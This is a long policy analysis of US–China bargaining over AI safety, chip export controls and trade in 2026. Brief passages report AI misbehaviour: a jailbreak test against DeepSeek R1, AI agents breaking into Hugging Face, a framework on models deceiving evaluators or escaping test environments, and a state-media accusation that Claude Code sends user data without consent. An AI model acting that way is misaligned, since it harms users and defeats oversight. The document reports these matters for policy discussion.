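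The United States also has reasons to want Chinese manufacturing protected from cyberattacks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) repeats a warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as badly as the COVID pandemic did. American companies would run short of parts even if their own computers were safe.

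Weak safeguards in Chinese models are also a problem for the United States. In a US government test using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic cites this result as a reason for democracies to stay ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander treat a similar finding about Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a reason to cooperate with China, because anyone can download such a model no matter how far ahead American companies are.

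Self-interest supports some agreements more strongly than others. Each government wants to hear about dangerous accidents in the other country and wants the other's developers to be careful, so both have reason enough to share warnings and some safety methods. A slowdown requires each government to hold back its own companies, which it will do willingly only if it thinks their work is dangerous or expects its rival to hold back too.

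McGuire agrees that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate, but doubts that China's leaders feel the danger strongly enough. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but within a year of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Hugging Face break-in was a much milder shock, and two months later the United States and China agreed only on a channel for warnings.

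## What Beijing wants from the talks

China's leaders now warn publicly that AI could escape human control, but they have not said what limits they would accept to prevent it. Three weeks before the September summit, Xiao (2026), deputy director of CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue. This left Washington to propose many of the topics.

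Most of the public evidence about China's aims comes from a speech by Xi, short answers from ministry spokesmen and commentary in state media. Only Xi and the ministries speak for the government, but news reports often don't clearly distinguish their statements from the commentary.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to encourage open-source AI, keep the technology "always under human control", respect each other's cultures and recognize the important role of the United Nations. He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He didn't name a country that does this, but the complaint fits American chip controls.

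On safety, Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general.

Chinese officials use the word "control" in several senses, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati therefore doubts that the speech proves China's leaders share the main worry of many Western safety researchers, that a very capable system might pursue its own goals. An essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power.

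Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consulting firm, thinks the new emphasis on safety reflects China's progress. While Chinese models were well behind, officials treated the dangers of the most advanced models as remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead abroad has to address concerns in other countries. Lu leaves open whether words will lead to action.

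Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and he did not propose slowing down. The comparison suggests that he wants safety measures that let development continue.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, but Xinhua's summary mentions no power to inspect models or restrict their development.

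Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years. China will also help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that such offers appeal to the majority of governments, which have no leading AI companies of their own.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to get poorer countries to build on Chinese AI. China's earlier attempts to set up technology organizations had little success, and Schaefer wants to see a wider range of members before concluding that this one is gaining influence. Xiao notes that some in Washington regard WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

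China presents its talks with Washington as part of this global effort. On September 28 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, says cooperation should not create a "G2" in which two countries run the world's AI. Sun wants the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons extended to Britain, France and Russia and taken to the UN.

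If officials share Sun's view, Beijing may want other countries to adopt any agreement it reaches with Washington. That could help American companies by binding more of their competitors, but it would also bring many more governments into the negotiation.

### The state broadcaster's conditions

On August 30 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set two conditions for talks. The two governments had to agree on how to separate security threats from technological competition. The United States also had to prove that its companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion could begin. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Its posts are better evidence of Beijing's views than an ordinary newspaper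 column, but no ministry appears to have publicly adopted the conditions.

Keeping terrorists from using AI to build a weapon is clearly about security, while protecting an American company's market share is about competition. Anthropic's Mythos is much harder to classify because its ability to find software flaws is both a commercial advantage and a possible weapon. According to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese officials worry that someone could use it against China, and they also ask why Anthropic won't let China use such systems for normal purposes.

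The demand that American companies be the first to follow the rules came with a long attack on Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) accuses the company's programming tool, Claude Code, of sending user data to remote servers without users' consent and of making decisions for them. The post also complains that Washington cut the government's pre-release access to new models from 90 days to 30 and kept the scheme voluntary. In the account's view, America is in no position to write safety rules for others while it is so lenient at home.

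The post also accused Washington of trying to make its own "safety boundaries" the global default. There is some basis for this. In May, Bessent told Reuters that the United States would build its values and best practices into AI models and then spread them worldwide. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), cites the remark as evidence that the United States wants to set global norms.

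Three weeks after the post, the two delegations discussed AI in New York, although Washington had not publicly met either condition. The conditions were probably a bargaining position, though Beijing could say the exchange was too short to be substantive.

### Who attacked Amodei's proposal, and why

Amodei's September essay asked for a slowdown, but it also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop distillation. Chinese reactions came quickly, and from several places:

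| Date | Source | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Global Times, a state-run newspaper | Called the essay in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI |
| September 14 | Guo, for the Foreign Ministry | Said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance |
| September 14 | Global Times | Said the real aim was to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance |
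| September 19 | Yuyuan Tantian | Said that supporters of a slowdown wanted to slow only the countries catching up |

The first two rows come from *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times. The others come from UDN's *央視「玉淵譚天」反擊 指用Anthropic等於把數據交給美國* and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国*.

Other accounts don't distinguish between these sources. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the Cold War phrase to Beijing and says an official reaction came from the Commerce Ministry. The Associated Press is more reliable here because it separates what the newspaper said from what the Foreign Ministry said. Xi does not appear to have commented on the essay.

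Guo's answer was much narrower than the newspaper's. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that Guo had responded to Amodei's description of China without taking a position on any particular method of pacing. The Chinese government has therefore not publicly rejected a joint slowdown.

Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, said in a Newsweek interview published on September 30 that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not put on brakes. Xie did not explain what the brakes would do, so his remark is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on development.

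The accusation that Amodei wants to keep China behind is largely accurate. He says openly that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and under his plan democracies would protect their own lead with chip controls and slow down only as far as that lead allowed. A Chinese official could easily see this as an offer to let America set the pace for both countries. But Amodei also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, and calling his plan containment doesn't address his warning about AI agents taking over the internet.

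Trump attacked calls for a slowdown because he feared the opposite, that a slowdown could let China move ahead. Either could happen, depending on the policy. A long American slowdown without effective chip controls would help China catch up, whereas a mild one with much tighter controls could leave China further behind.

Distrust of Anthropic is also common among Chinese researchers. In ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu argues that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu expects AI to match Liu's specialist programming work within a year, but keeps working because competitors would build the same systems anyway. Readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with the post. Many American developers give the same reason for racing, which suggests that some Chinese developers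 might accept a limit if they believed it applied to Anthropic too.

### How China regulates its own developers

China's binding AI rules mostly apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, some companies must pass a security assessment and file details of their service with regulators before launch. After launch, they must control harmful content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The rules also affect training, because regulators can inspect the data and algorithms behind a public service.

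A different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from the Chinese standards committee TC260, covers the dangers at the center of the slowdown debate: AI systems that improve themselves, deceive the people evaluating them or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check for safety problems during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access while a company trains a model.

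TC260 has also published a practice guide on using AI agents safely and consulted on another about building them. Neither is a mandatory national standard.

China has no close equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Its self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. Chinese officials could still order tests, but American negotiators may have trouble finding a Chinese body to compare testing methods with.

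American practice depends more on agreements with companies and on state laws:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Regulators may inspect data and algorithms behind a public service | Outside evaluators depend on the company's permission, as METR does at Anthropic |
| Before release | Security assessment and filing for some public services | Nominally voluntary government testing, with 30 days' access |
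| Independent auditors | No continuing role inside developers under current rules | Illinois will require audits from January 2028 |
| Models with published weights | Publishing the weights may not count as a public service | The federal testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models |

CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls* covers the Illinois law, SB 315. Yao (2026), secretary-general of the Fudan center, gives a Chinese perspective in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies*, criticizing the different treatment of open and closed models.

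Yuyuan Tantian has a point when it complains that American rules are voluntary, since Chinese regulators have a clearer legal right than American regulators do to ask how a company trained the model behind its chatbot. But China's most relevant document on loss of control is also voluntary, and METR's researchers at Anthropic probably see more of a model's development than any independent evaluator has a right to see in China. Washington can also act harshly, as it did when it used export controls to take Fable off the market.

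The gap for open-weight models is the most serious one for an agreement. A Chinese developer could avoid many of the binding rules by publishing a dangerous model without offering any service to the public. If both governments promised only to enforce their existing laws, American companies would get little protection from such a model.

### Why Beijing might accept limits

One possible reason Beijing wants talks is to protect the Communist Party's hold on power. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in a state-run magazine that foreign actors could use AI to destabilize Chinese society. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* summarizes the article, which describes faked videos of senior officials, cheaper cyberattacks and large-scale espionage. Chen also named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new risk.

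These fears give Beijing a strong reason to control how people use AI in China, but little reason to slow Chinese developers. They could even give it a reason to speed them up, since a government afraid of American cyberweapons will want good AI defenses of its own. Officials would have more reason to slow Chinese companies if they thought one of those companies' models might escape control.

Fear of an American AI accident is a better reason to cooperate. Xiao points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai helped contain them. A similar failure could hit China. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contacts in each government's agencies. The two countries could also agree on types of infrastructure to protect and write voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations.

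Beijing could get all of this without slowing its own companies. It would gain more from American restraint, and its position in the race would improve most if American companies slowed down while Chinese ones did not. A fixed ceiling on capabilities would also suit it fairly well, because Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. These preferences are inferred from China's incentives, and no Chinese official has publicly asked for such a ceiling.

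Even a joint pause might help China if both countries kept adding chips because, by Gan's calculation, its developers could then catch up with the paused American models sooner. Beijing would therefore have reason to prefer limits on models over limits on the growth of computing power.

### Why Beijing might refuse

An agreement that slowed both countries equally would leave China behind for as long as it lasted. Xie said the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", and Chinese commentators already describe American safety proposals as a way to stop China from catching up. An equal slowdown would confirm that suspicion unless China got something in return, such as a larger role in writing the rules or better access to chips.

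Beijing would not welcome inspections either. Sun writes that China and the United States will struggle to be open with each other about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems, because they distrust each other and verification is hard. Chinese officials might feel the same about data centers. American inspectors could learn how well Huawei's chips work, and might find smuggled Nvidia chips. China has not stated either objection, but a government would probably consider both before letting inspectors in.

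Of Beijing's goals, promoting Chinese open-weight models is the hardest to reconcile with strict safety rules. Schaefer thinks the models' popularity gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The Fudan center similarly expects Chinese software tools and cloud services to spread along with the models. An agreement that required developers to monitor their users or withhold dangerous weights would remove much of what attracts customers to Chinese models, while Anthropic and OpenAI could largely continue as before.

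That objection may weaken. Training is getting more expensive, and Zhipu and MiniMax now have shareholders who expect revenue, which is easier to earn from closed models. Schaefer also expects Beijing to require more testing before release and to tighten the rules on what Chinese companies may publish. It might also restrict foreign access to some open models, according to reports, though Arcesati says it is unclear whether officials are worried about safety or about losing know-how. If Chinese developers closed their best models for any of these reasons, a rule against publishing dangerous weights would affect them much less.

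## How chip controls and trade shape the bargain

Before the September summit, Beijing's clearest request was for looser American controls on chips. It also wanted relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post relaying reports from Nikkei and Reuters. The Americans wanted to talk about cyberattacks and distillation. Each government therefore has something the other wants, and each can seriously harm the other's economy.

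### What each government can offer or withhold

| Lever | Who controls it | Position in early December 2026 | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | US | The H200 is the best chip available under license | Not after delivery |
| Remote access to chips | US | Large rentals to Chinese companies need a license | Yes |
| Chipmaking tools | US and allies | Restricted, with some exceptions | New sales can stop, but installed machines remain |
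| Tariffs | US | Reduced until January 10 | Yes |
| Rare earths | China | Extra export controls paused until January 10 | Yes |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | China | Export ban paused until January 27 | Yes |
| Access to the Chinese chip market | China | Beijing blocks large H200 imports | Yes |
| Restraint in publishing open-weight models | China | No public offer | Yes, but nobody can recall published weights |

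If the United States allowed chip sales in exchange for a Chinese promise to hold back open-weight models, Beijing could break the promise at any time, but Washington could not recover the chips already sold. Rented computing power is safer to offer because the owner of the data center can cut it off.

China's mineral controls vary in strength. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but mines only 36 percent of the world's antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024 to retaliate for Biden's chip controls, and suspended the ban a year later. American manufacturers also need Chinese rare earths for products such as guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To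 Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that American data centers use many Chinese components.

The Supreme Court has limited the president's power to impose certain tariffs, so the think tank CEPA expects the US government to rely more on export controls. Controls on chipmaking tools need help from allies, particularly the Netherlands. Bauerle Danzman (2026) points out in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the Dutch toolmaker ASML gets nearly 30 percent of its sales from Chinese customers. The Dutch government therefore has little reason to enforce strict rules while Washington makes its own deals with Beijing.

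### Approved chips with few buyers

The United States first imposed broad limits on advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In 2025 Trump began to allow some sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed in August to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25 percent cut.

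A January 2026 rule let officials approve H200 sales to China case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), these sales could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

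Far fewer chips reached mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The Straits Times reported that Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chip industry.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Those sales equaled less than 5 percent of Nvidia's average quarterly revenue in its previous fiscal year. In 2022, Chinese orders provided more than 20 percent of its sales, Lawfare reports. Offering more H200s would therefore give Washington little bargaining power unless Beijing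 changed its import policy.

### The rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips by renting time on them from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

The rule requires a license to supply covered chips to a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments or a small service without triggering the rule, but not enough for a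 frontier training run.

Splitting a large job among several sites would not avoid the limit, because data centers that share work count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) from the law firm Jones Day. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

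The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Commerce Department says a 2023 rule already banned such rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in the National Law Review, is somewhat skeptical of this claim because the earlier rule did not expressly mention selling computing power as a service.

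Moonshot reportedly expects to go more than a year between major releases if it loses all overseas compute. It may keep some, because officials will consider license applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Washington could license some rentals if Beijing offered something in return.

Domestic politics affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. American intelligence services reportedly concluded that the former Megaspeed executive had passed information to Beijing, which denied the allegations. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm the scandal without antagonizing Beijing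 too much. Trump then urged Nvidia to reinstate Huang, and its board did so on November 23, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

### Trade pressure for a joint slowdown

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it "permanently in second place". They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that restrains both countries.

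Gan's game helps show when such a threat could work. In the original game, a joint pause gives each country half of the control over advanced AI. Suppose instead that a pause preserves the American lead and China expects only a share s. Suppose also that Chinese officials see a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whether they pause or race. Pausing would give China 0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2, while racing for half of the control would give it 0.9 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.9. If refusing the deal brings trade pressure that costs China t, it should accept when

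0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2 ≥ 1.9 − t,

which means s must be at least (1.2 − t)/3.6.

Without pressure, China would want at least a third of the control. If pressure reduced its payoff by 0.6, it would accept a sixth. These values are only illustrative, but they show that Washington could also offer better terms, such as a ceiling that let Chinese developers catch up. Persuading Chinese officials that racing is dangerous would help too. If they believed Gan's figure of a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, they would accept a twelfth of the control without any pressure.

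The threat would also have to be believable, but Washington backed down in the 2025 trade war after Trump raised tariffs and China restricted rare earths. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year after trade negotiations, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

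Limiting compute may cost the United States less than a broad trade war. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that total revenue would not fall because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, Washington can keep up this pressure at least until supply catches up with demand.

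But Washington has already imposed the rental limits without publicly asking China to slow down in return. To use them as Goldstein and Salib suggest, it would now have to offer to relax them or threaten something worse. Trump would also have to want a joint slowdown, which he rejected in September. Without a promise from him, China has little reason to make concessions.

### Whether controls backfire

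Critics of this approach think pressure will confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety proposals are meant to hold China back. After Amodei's September essay, telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* says that China is narrowing the gap in models and expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States. China could therefore be agreeing to a ceiling just as its advantages begin to matter more.

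China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, which it said violated the two leaders' understandings. Yet the Shenzhen summit went ahead, and on November 24 China extended the pause on its minerals ban. So tighter controls did not end high-level contact, though it's too early to know whether they damaged the working talks. Such controls may do more harm to negotiations over a slowdown, because Beijing would have to trust that Washington wanted safety and not only a larger lead.

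The other objection is that controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who can't buy American chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030. The figures below come from its note *Recursive Self-Denial*:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
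|---|---|---|
| Rent compute to China through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

By IFP's formula, strict controls would add almost six months to the American lead if Chinese production grew slowly, but less than two and a half months if it grew quickly. If the controls caused the faster growth, the United States would have five times as much compute as China under either policy, so the controls would have added nothing to the American lead by 2030, although they would have helped before then.

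That is probably too pessimistic about controls, because Beijing was committed to making its own chips long before the controls began. According to Just Security, the historian Chris Miller estimates that China has spent roughly as much as the whole American CHIPS Act, about $53 billion, almost every year since 2014. Beijing's refusal to let in H200s also shows that it will protect its chipmakers even when Washington is willing to sell. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that strict controls would now add little to China's push to make its own chips but would slow Chinese AI.

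### Safety talks kept apart from chips

The two governments could discuss accidents and dangerous misuse while continuing to fight over chips. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, outlines such a forum in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with OpenAI's Astra. Officials would meet every three months in a neutral country and leave the wider technological competition aside. They would discuss topics including nuclear command, biological threats, incident warnings and financial stability.

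Chipmakers would gain little from this bargain, since sales to China would still depend on trade policy. American model developers would have a modest amount of extra work reporting incidents and explaining tests, but the controls that slow their Chinese competitors would stay in place. The American developers would still have no protection from a dangerous Chinese open-weight model.

The arrangement would collapse if Beijing suspended the dialogue to protest a new control, or if Washington canceled meetings to punish distillation. Bishop proposes that Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which would make this more likely because Bessent's Treasury also helped write the November rule.

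### Chips traded for limits

A more ambitious bargain would give Chinese companies more compute if they accepted limits on training and tested models before publishing their weights. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a way to restrict the sales, though it does not propose limits on training. The United States would export chips that match the quality of China's own and aim for a fixed advantage in compute.

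Suppose the governments set that advantage at six to one. If American companies added the equivalent of six million chips in a year, China could add one million. If it made 600,000 itself, it could import or rent the other 400,000. If Chinese factories later made a million, Washington would have nothing left to offer. The bargain is therefore worth most to Beijing while its own chips are scarce, and Washington would need to use that period to secure limits that both governments wanted to keep.

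Short rental licenses would be the best incentive to offer Chinese developers. A cloud company could provide compute for three months at a time, with renewal only if the developer had kept to the limits. Inspectors could also see what ran on the rented chips more easily than they could inspect a data center in China. They would still need another way to check Chinese-made chips, which a developer could use for forbidden work.

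Nvidia would gain sales or demand from cloud companies, which would earn rental income. American developers would face better-equipped competitors and might wait longer for their own chips. In return, they could get a rule that makes Chinese developers test open-weight models before release, which chip controls alone can't secure. That is a good trade only if the rule covers published weights as well as services inside China.

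Beijing might reject these terms because they would leave it dependent on machines that Washington could switch off. Congress could also block them. As of early December, lawmakers were negotiating to add tighter chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and Amodei supported three of the proposals, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If Congress removed the government's freedom to issue licenses, American negotiators would have less to offer. But leaving officials that freedom gives companies a reason to lobby them. Bauerle Danzman notes that Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, as access to the Chinese market came to depend on deals with the president.

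### Tighter controls without a deal

The United States could also give up on a bargain and try to slow Chinese developers on its own. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* proposes banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, Washington ends H200 licenses and closes off smuggling and remote access. This raises the American advantage in 2027 from six times to 12 times, which by IFP's formula adds a little more than three months to the lead.

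American developers would gain most from this policy because they would have weaker competitors and more room to slow down without falling behind. Chipmakers would lose Chinese customers, though a chip shortage elsewhere would limit the damage for now. Phil Kerpen, an advocate who defends chip exports, calls such controls "sanctions on ourselves". South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some shipments to China because of the November rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

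Without an agreement, though, Chinese developers could still use their compute however they liked, including to publish dangerous models, and American inspectors would have no right to visit their data centers. The policy would fail if smugglers supplied enough chips, if Chinese production grew quickly, or if shortages of Chinese minerals forced Washington to retreat as it did in 2025. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between strict controls and open dealing, partly because officials fear retaliation. That could leave chipmakers unsure what they may sell and American developers unsure how long their lead will last.

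### The AI dialogue inside the trade truce

Several deadlines fall close together this winter:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 14–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami |
| January 10, 2027 | Tariff relief and the pause on extra Chinese rare-earth controls end |
| January 19 | Public comments on the remote-access rule close |
| January 27 | China's pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports ends |
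| February 17 | Data centers already serving large Chinese customers need licenses |

Beijing must decide about the minerals before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the new rule, so it has a reason to extend the pauses only briefly and keep the threat available. China had wanted a much longer truce, but the United States refused, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε καθεστώς χαμηλών δασμών ύψους 60 δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων*. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit did not settle the disputes over tariffs, rare earths or technology.

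Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks brings in officials who can make concessions, but it also means that disputes unrelated to AI can interrupt the dialogue. Washington and Beijing disagree about soybean purchases, arms for Taiwan and rare-earth supplies to Japan. If five such disputes each independently had a 10 percent chance of stopping the trade talks in a given year, the chance of at least one stoppage would be 41 percent.

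The connection can also discourage the American government from raising real problems. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that during 2025 Washington refrained from punishing Chinese cyberespionage with new controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce. Officials might likewise hesitate to complain about distillation or a concealed AI accident. Elmgren and Koh's plan to have diplomats run the incident channel would at least keep that channel separate from the trade talks.
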